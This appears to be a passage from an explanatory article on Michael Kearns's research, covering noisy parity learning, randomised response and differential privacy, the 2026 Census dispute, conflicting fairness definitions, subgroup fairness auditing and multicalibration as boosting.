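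Queries, by contrast, reveal almost nothing about the subset. If all instances are equally likely and the learner asks how often bit 1 and the label are both 1, the answer is exactly 1/4 for every subset except two. It is 1/2 if the subset contains only bit 1, and 0 if the subset is empty.

Kearns proved that no choice of property does much better. Over all parity functions on n bits, the variance of the true answer to any query is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, the true answer differs from the average by more than the tolerance for fewer than one function in 10²⁶. The learner may therefore receive the average in reply to every query, and a million such replies would still leave nearly all the functions possible. The proof needs no unproven assumption about computing time. In 1994, Avrim Blum and colleagues strengthened the result to cover weak learning, so boosting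 cannot help either.

Noise also makes the usual method for learning parity unreliable. The method solves equations by adding many of them together, and each addition makes an error in the result more likely. The sum of s labels is right with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)ˢ/2. At a noise rate of η = 0.2, this probability is 0.68 for two labels, 0.508 for eight, and almost exactly 1/2 for fifty.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a way to add fewer examples by starting with many more of them. With 100 bits divided into four blocks of 25, their method goes as follows:

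1. Sort the examples into groups with identical last blocks. In each group, add one example to all the others and then discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero.
2. Do the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining example is now the sum of eight original ones and can have 1s only in its first block.
3. Find a sum that consists of a 1 followed by 99 zeros. Its label indicates whether bit 1 is in the hidden subset, and at η = 0.2 it is right 50.8 per cent of the time.
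4. Repeat with new examples and take a majority vote, then treat the other bits in the same way.

Each attempt uses about 134 million examples and finds a suitable sum roughly 63 per cent of the time. The vote needs tens of thousands of successful attempts, but this is still far less work than checking all 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions. In general, the method takes 2^O(n/log n) examples and about as much time, which is slightly less than exponential.

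If the hidden subset lies within roughly the first log n · log log n bits, the method runs in polynomial time, but the class still contains too many uncorrelated functions to be learned efficiently from statistical queries. Blum and colleagues had thus found the first class that is efficiently learnable with noise but not from statistical queries. Kearns's definition of learning with noise requires a running time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), which their method does not achieve, so their result is for a fixed noise rate.

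No polynomial-time method is known for parity functions on all n bits. In September 2026, Kothari, Lin and Manohar wrote in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* that the best algorithms for more than 20 years had been the 2003 method and a 2005 variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky that needs far fewer examples but more time.

Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard to learn, but cryptographers rely on its difficulty. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call its hardness a foundational assumption. A central open question, they write, is whether random instances are as hard as the worst cases of some other problem. *Beyond LWE* (October 2026) examined what would follow if quantum computers could solve the dihedral coset problem, which is important for other ciphers. The version of that problem closest to noisy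 parity gave no new attack, because solving it already required an algorithm for noisy parity.

### Randomised response and privacy

Survey researchers had used Kearns's correction for noise decades earlier, in surveys designed to protect respondents' privacy. In a method Stanley Warner devised in 1965, respondents answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. They can decide which to do by rolling a die in private. If p is the true share of "yes", the reported share is (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = 1/3 + p/3, so if 40 per cent say yes, the true rate is 20 per cent. This is the formula from the noisy-label example with η = 1/3 and a question for which the "label" always matters: (0.40 − 1/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 0.20.

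In this survey, the true answer is yes for only one in three of the people who say yes, so a single answer proves little. Differential privacy makes this kind of protection a general guarantee. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. In Warner's survey, changing a true "no" to a true "yes" raises the chance of a "yes" response from 1/3 to 2/3, a factor of 2, so ε is ln 2, or about 0.69. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and the guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows.

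Warner's method provides local privacy, in which people randomise their own data before handing them over. In the central model, a trusted agency collects the true data and randomises only what it publishes. Local privacy removes the need to trust an agency but makes estimates less accurate. With 1,000 respondents, the 20 per cent estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, against 1.3 points if everyone answers truthfully.

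*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 2008, proved that a class is learnable with a polynomial amount of data in the local private model if and only if it is in the statistical query model.

One direction of the proof extends Warner's survey. To answer a statistical query, the learner asks each person in a group whether the property holds for their record, and they reply by randomised response. The learner then corrects the total for the randomisation. It never sees anyone's instance or label, whereas under classification noise it sees the instance intact.

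The other direction surprised Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, because local methods can be much more complicated than a yes-or-no survey. A query learner has to produce reports that look like those of real people without seeing any records. It can draw trial reports from a fixed distribution and accept each with a probability that depends on how often real people would send it. Differential privacy limits how much that frequency can vary from one record to another, so coarse statistical queries are accurate enough to set the acceptance probabilities.

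Under the same equivalence, questioning everyone once, with no follow-up, corresponds to fixing all the statistical queries in advance. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a variant of parity that is easy to learn locally when later questions can depend on earlier answers, at least if all instances are equally likely. Without follow-up questions, learning it takes exponentially many people. This matters in practice because a second round of questions is often expensive or impossible.

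Parity also separates local from central privacy. A local learner needs exponentially many people to learn parity, because a query learner needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. A trusted agency can learn it efficiently, with about 1/ε times as many records as a learner that ignores privacy. The agency solves the equations from a random subset of the records and sometimes refuses to answer, with probabilities chosen to hide any one person's influence. This works because the records have correct labels. Central privacy therefore appears to restrict learning less than noisy labels do, even though both require an algorithm that does not depend much on any single example.

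### Kearns's other work at AT&T

Kearns also wrote a textbook with Umesh Vazirani, *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (1994), which includes a tutorial version of the noise theorem. In 1996 he and Yishay Mansour proved that programs such as C4.5, which grow decision trees from the top down, are boosting algorithms. If the tests at each node always give a small edge over guessing, the tree can reach any desired accuracy, though the size it needs depends on how the program chooses among tests. Kearns and Satinder Singh worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Their 1998 algorithm, E³, builds a model of the situations it has met often, then either uses the model to collect rewards or heads for less familiar situations. They proved that it achieves nearly the best possible reward in time polynomial in the number of situations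 and in how far ahead the program must plan.

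## The Ethical Algorithm: privacy and fairness as constraints

Kearns joined the University of Pennsylvania in January 2002. In 2019 he and his colleague Aaron Roth published *The Ethical Algorithm*, an equation-free book for general readers. Its central proposal is to write social values into algorithms as mathematical constraints. In July 2020 they summarised the argument for other researchers in *Ethical Algorithm Design*.

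### The argument

The book starts from the premise that a training program searches a huge space of models for the one that makes the fewest errors, so nobody should expect that model to have any other property. In a 2019 talk about the book, Kearns described a college that uses school grades and SAT scores to predict which applicants will succeed. One minority group is as well prepared as the majority but has lower SAT scores because its members cannot afford coaching and repeat tests. The single cut-off line with the fewest errors overall suits the majority, and in his example it rejects every qualified minority applicant. Kearns and Roth believe that most documented cases of algorithmic bias were unintended in this way.

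The remedy is to give the algorithm a definition of fairness precise enough for a computer to use. The college could require that the rejection rates for qualified applicants in the two groups differ by at most five percentage points, and then look for the most accurate line that meets this condition.

Such a condition usually lowers accuracy, since the unconstrained search has already found the line with the fewest errors. But the loss depends on what other restrictions apply. Kearns said that a separate line for each group would be both fairer and more accurate, but many laws forbid the use of race as an input. The data can also be misleading, because developers often use arrests as a stand-in for crime, or medical spending as a stand-in for illness. A constrained model that matches such records less closely is not necessarily worse at predicting crime or illness.

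People therefore have to choose a definition and decide how much accuracy to give up for it. Researchers can plot error against unfairness, but Kearns said that picking a point on the curve is "where science has to stop and policy has to start". The publisher's description of the book calls laws, regulations and watchdog groups "woefully inadequate". Kearns was more modest in his talk, where he agreed that better laws are needed but argued that companies can improve their algorithms now, while laws take time.

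### Privacy and the US Census

Kearns and Roth consider privacy the most mature part of this programme because researchers have largely settled on one definition, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result.

Most companies rely on anonymisation instead. They delete names and make other details less exact, for example by replacing ages with decades. Kearns showed how this can fail using the example of a neighbour, Rebecca, who is 55 and has been a patient at two hospitals. Two records in the first hospital's anonymised data match her, one for a patient with HIV and one for a patient with colitis. Three records match in the second hospital's data. Only the HIV diagnosis appears in both sets of matches, so anyone who combines them learns that Rebecca has HIV. Neither hospital had accounted for other data when it anonymised its own.

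Differential privacy rules out only harm that depends on a person's own data. It permits harm that results from a study's general findings. For example, a smoker who took part in the 1950s research on lung cancer might have faced higher insurance premiums because of its findings, but the researchers would have found the same link between smoking and cancer without that smoker's record.

Kearns called the 2020 US Census a "big moonshot test" of differential privacy, which involves adding random noise to statistics. Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep personal information confidential, and the bureau had decided to use this method for all the statistics it published from that census.

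The main objection is that the noise can make counts for small places inaccurate. If it typically changes a count by five people, it makes no practical difference in a county of 100,000 but is a 10 per cent error in a village of 50. Less noise would make the village's figure more accurate but protect its residents' privacy less.

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, ordered it to stop using noise. According to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), a critical account from an association of data users, the bureau may now protect privacy only by coarsening or withholding figures. The department said its aim was accuracy. APDU replies that modern methods often give more accurate data than rounding does, and that even critics of the 2020 method are worried about the order.

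By August the bureau had indefinitely delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that the data states use to redraw electoral districts might also shrink. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026), in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, warned that health researchers could lose some of the race and ethnicity data they depend on. Census officials conceded that the rule will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

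The order leaves the bureau with the kind of coarsening Kearns considers fundamentally flawed, unless the bureau withholds enough data to compensate. The dispute is about how much accuracy to give up for privacy, which Kearns and Roth always said was a policy question. Differential privacy had a mature definition, but that did not keep it in use at the bureau, the agency that had tested it most publicly.

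### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Fairness has no single agreed definition, and some reasonable definitions are incompatible. Researchers proved the incompatibility after a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of those rated high risk went on to reoffend.

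Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that one led to the other. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose that, in each group, a tool rates 60 per cent of reoffenders as high risk, and 60 per cent of the people it rates high risk reoffend.

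| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend and rated high risk | 306 | 234 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high risk | 204 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 204 of 490 (42%) | 156 of 610 (26%) |

The tool treats the two groups identically by two measures and very differently by a third. In general,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate),

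where p is the share who reoffend and v is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. If v is the same for two groups and p is not, at least one of the two error rates must differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and so on for every score.
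- Balance among reoffenders: their average score, x, is the same in both groups.
- Balance among everyone else: their average score, y, is also the same in both groups.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p(1 − x + y). If this holds for two different values of p, then y must be 0 and x must be 1, which means perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The same limit applies to approximate versions of the conditions and to scores assigned by human judges.

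### Fairness gerrymandering

Even a single definition of fairness can mislead if the groups are too broad. Suppose a population consists of equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a rule accepts every Black man and every white woman but rejects every Black woman and every white man. The acceptance rate is 50 per cent for men, for women, for Black people and for white people, so checking race and sex separately reveals no disparity.

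Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts for political advantage. They proposed checking a large family of overlapping subgroups. A rule satisfies subgroup fairness with limit γ if, for every group in the family,

(group's share of the population) × (gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ.

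Here γ is an allowed amount of unfairness and is unrelated to a weak learner's edge. Black women are 1/4 of the population, and their acceptance rate of zero is 1/2 below the overall rate, so the unfairness is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Women as a whole are 1/2 of the population and are accepted at the overall rate, so the unfairness for them is 1/2 × 0 = 0. A second version compares false positive rates and counts only the people whose correct label is negative.

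The family cannot include every possible group, because any imperfect rule is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore use groups defined by simple rules on protected attributes, such as combinations of race, sex and age. They weight each gap by group size because nobody can estimate the rate of a tiny group reliably. This weighting gives small minorities weaker protection. With a limit of 0.005, the gap can be at most 5 percentage points for a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, but it can reach 50 points for a group that makes up 1 per cent.

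### Auditing as weak learning

Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million combinations. The data needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the computing time needed to check the groups one by one soon becomes impossibly long. Computing time, rather than data, was also the difficulty in Kearns's 1988 class project.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learner does not assume that any rule in its class fits the data perfectly. If some rule in the class beats guessing by a given amount, a weak agnostic learner must find one that beats guessing by a smaller amount. Kearns, Schapire and Linda Sellie had studied agnostic learning in a 1994 paper.

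The auditor turns an audit into a learning problem by treating the rule's decisions as labels and trying to predict them from the protected attributes alone. In the four-group example, the prediction "rejected if a Black woman, otherwise accepted" is right for everyone except white men, or 75 per cent of the time. When the overall acceptance rate is one half, a group with unfairness u gives a prediction that is right with probability 1/2 + 2u, and here u is 1/8. Conversely, any simple prediction that beats guessing identifies a group that the rule treats differently.

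The equivalence means that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit in every case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. But people routinely use boosting and other practical methods on learning problems that are hard in theory, and they can use the same methods to audit. Such an audit can prove that a rule is unfair but not that it is fair, because it may miss the worst group.

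### The learner and the auditor

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, the Learner and the Auditor. Each round has two steps:

1. The Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total of error and penalties for unfairness to the groups the Auditor has named so far.
2. The Auditor examines the average behaviour of all the classifiers chosen so far and names the group with the greatest unfairness. If that unfairness is within the limit, it adds no penalty.

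The final classifier picks one of the Learner's past choices at random for each decision, so two people with identical records can get different answers.

The proof relies on a 1996 theorem by Freund and Schapire about repeated games. If the Learner does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the Auditor always gives nearly its best reply, their average play approaches the best compromise between error and fairness. Hedge gives the Learner's side of this guarantee, but it keeps a weight for every option, and there are far too many classifiers for that. Kearns and colleagues instead used a method that adds random noise to the record of past losses and then picks the classifier with the lowest loss in the noisy record.

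This version provably finishes in polynomial time if both programs can solve their learning problems exactly, which is hard in the worst case. The bound on the number of rounds is very large, at about 66 billion for 1,994 records, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. The experiments used a simpler version, guaranteed only to converge eventually, in which each program responds to the average of the other's past choices.

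### The experiments

The main test used data on 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes, most of them about race. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30 per cent for violent crime, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm produced a range of classifiers, from one with 12 per cent error and unfairness of 0.025 to one with 21 per cent error and no detected unfairness.

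In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) added three data sets and compared the method with one that equalises false positive rates only for single attributes.

| Data set | Records | Protected attributes | Did the game settle? | Was fairness on single attributes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Yes | No |
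| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Yes | Nearly |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | No, even after 180,000 rounds | No |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Less clearly | No |

On the crime data, unfairness fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 12 to 16 per cent. For a group making up 10 per cent of the data, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 26 points to under 5. On the student data, the method removed all detected unfairness while raising the error by about two points. So gerrymandering can arise without anyone intending it, although it did not in the law school data.

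The Auditor might have missed worse cases of unfairness, so Kearns and colleagues reduced the crime data to two protected attributes and tested 400 groups one by one. The greatest unfairness fell from 0.028 to less than 0.0028 over about 1,300 rounds. This supports the method for two attributes but is little evidence that it works for 18. All the results are also for the training data, so they do not show how fair the classifiers would be to new people.

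### Multicalibration as boosting

Multicalibration is a counterpart of subgroup fairness for numerical predictions. It requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a large family. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it independently, at about the same time as subgroup fairness. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023), by Globus-Harris, Harrison, Kearns, Roth and colleagues, showed that a simple algorithm for achieving multicalibration is also a boosting algorithm.

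Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a 50 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and 50 of them repay. The model is calibrated for these people as a whole. But if 35 of the 50 women and 15 of the 50 men repaid, it is miscalibrated for each group. Changing the predictions to 70 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men corrects this and lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

The algorithm repeats this kind of correction. In each round it sorts people into sets by their current prediction, runs an ordinary regression on each set, and replaces the old predictions with the new ones, rounded to a fixed scale. It stops when the error no longer falls. Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that a model is multicalibrated exactly when no function in the chosen class can reduce its error on any of these sets.

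The functions act as weak hypotheses. Each one only has to predict slightly better than a constant, much as AdaBoost's rules only have to beat a coin toss. If, for every set of people whose true chances differ, some function in the class can do this, the algorithm reaches the best predictions that the recorded data allow. Without this condition, a multicalibrated model can still fall short of those predictions. Unlike AdaBoost's guarantee, this one does not require a perfect rule to exist.

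Here fairness improves accuracy, so the book's general warning does not apply to every definition of fairness. The definitions still conflict, because a calibrated model cannot also meet Kleinberg and colleagues' requirement of balanced average scores when groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect.

One experiment used the algorithm to predict income from 500,000 census records. With single-test trees, it had lower error than gradient boosting, a standard method, and was much better calibrated. With deeper trees, it was more likely to overfit, and gradient boosting had lower squared error but not better calibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the approach to other measures of error, including the exponential loss that AdaBoost minimises.

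### Social context and generative AI

Andrew Selbst and colleagues objected in 2019 that research on fair algorithms considers a model apart from the people and institutions around it. Kearns and Roth largely accept this. They wrote that the field "tends to focus myopically on isolated machine learning problems", while real unfairness usually arises in larger systems. They propose modeling more of the system, using game theory to predict how people will respond to an algorithm. In the book's example of navigation apps, total driving time can be a third higher than necessary if every driver takes the route that is fastest for them.

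This answers only part of the objection. Game theory can describe how people respond to incentives, but it cannot correct a label that measures the wrong thing. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records overstate crime there, and a constraint based on those records equalises the wrong error rates. Kearns and Roth describe this problem. They argue that precise definitions expose such choices, but someone who knows how the data came about still has to notice the error.

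Kearns has been an Amazon Scholar since June 2020, working on fairness, privacy and related topics at Amazon Web Services. His posts for the company include one on responsible AI "in the generative era" (May 2023), one with Roth on lessons learned at Amazon (November 2023) and one on the scientific frontiers of agentic AI, or systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (September 2025).

Differential privacy is the definition in the book that applies most directly to these systems, because it restricts how a model learns from people's data, whatever the model produces. Kearns noted in 2019 that the standard training method for neural networks does not guarantee privacy, but that a version with added noise does. The fairness definitions are harder to apply. A lender can count the people it wrongly turned down, but a program that writes stories has no correct answers to compare its output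 with, so someone must first decide what to count, such as how often the doctor in a story is a man.
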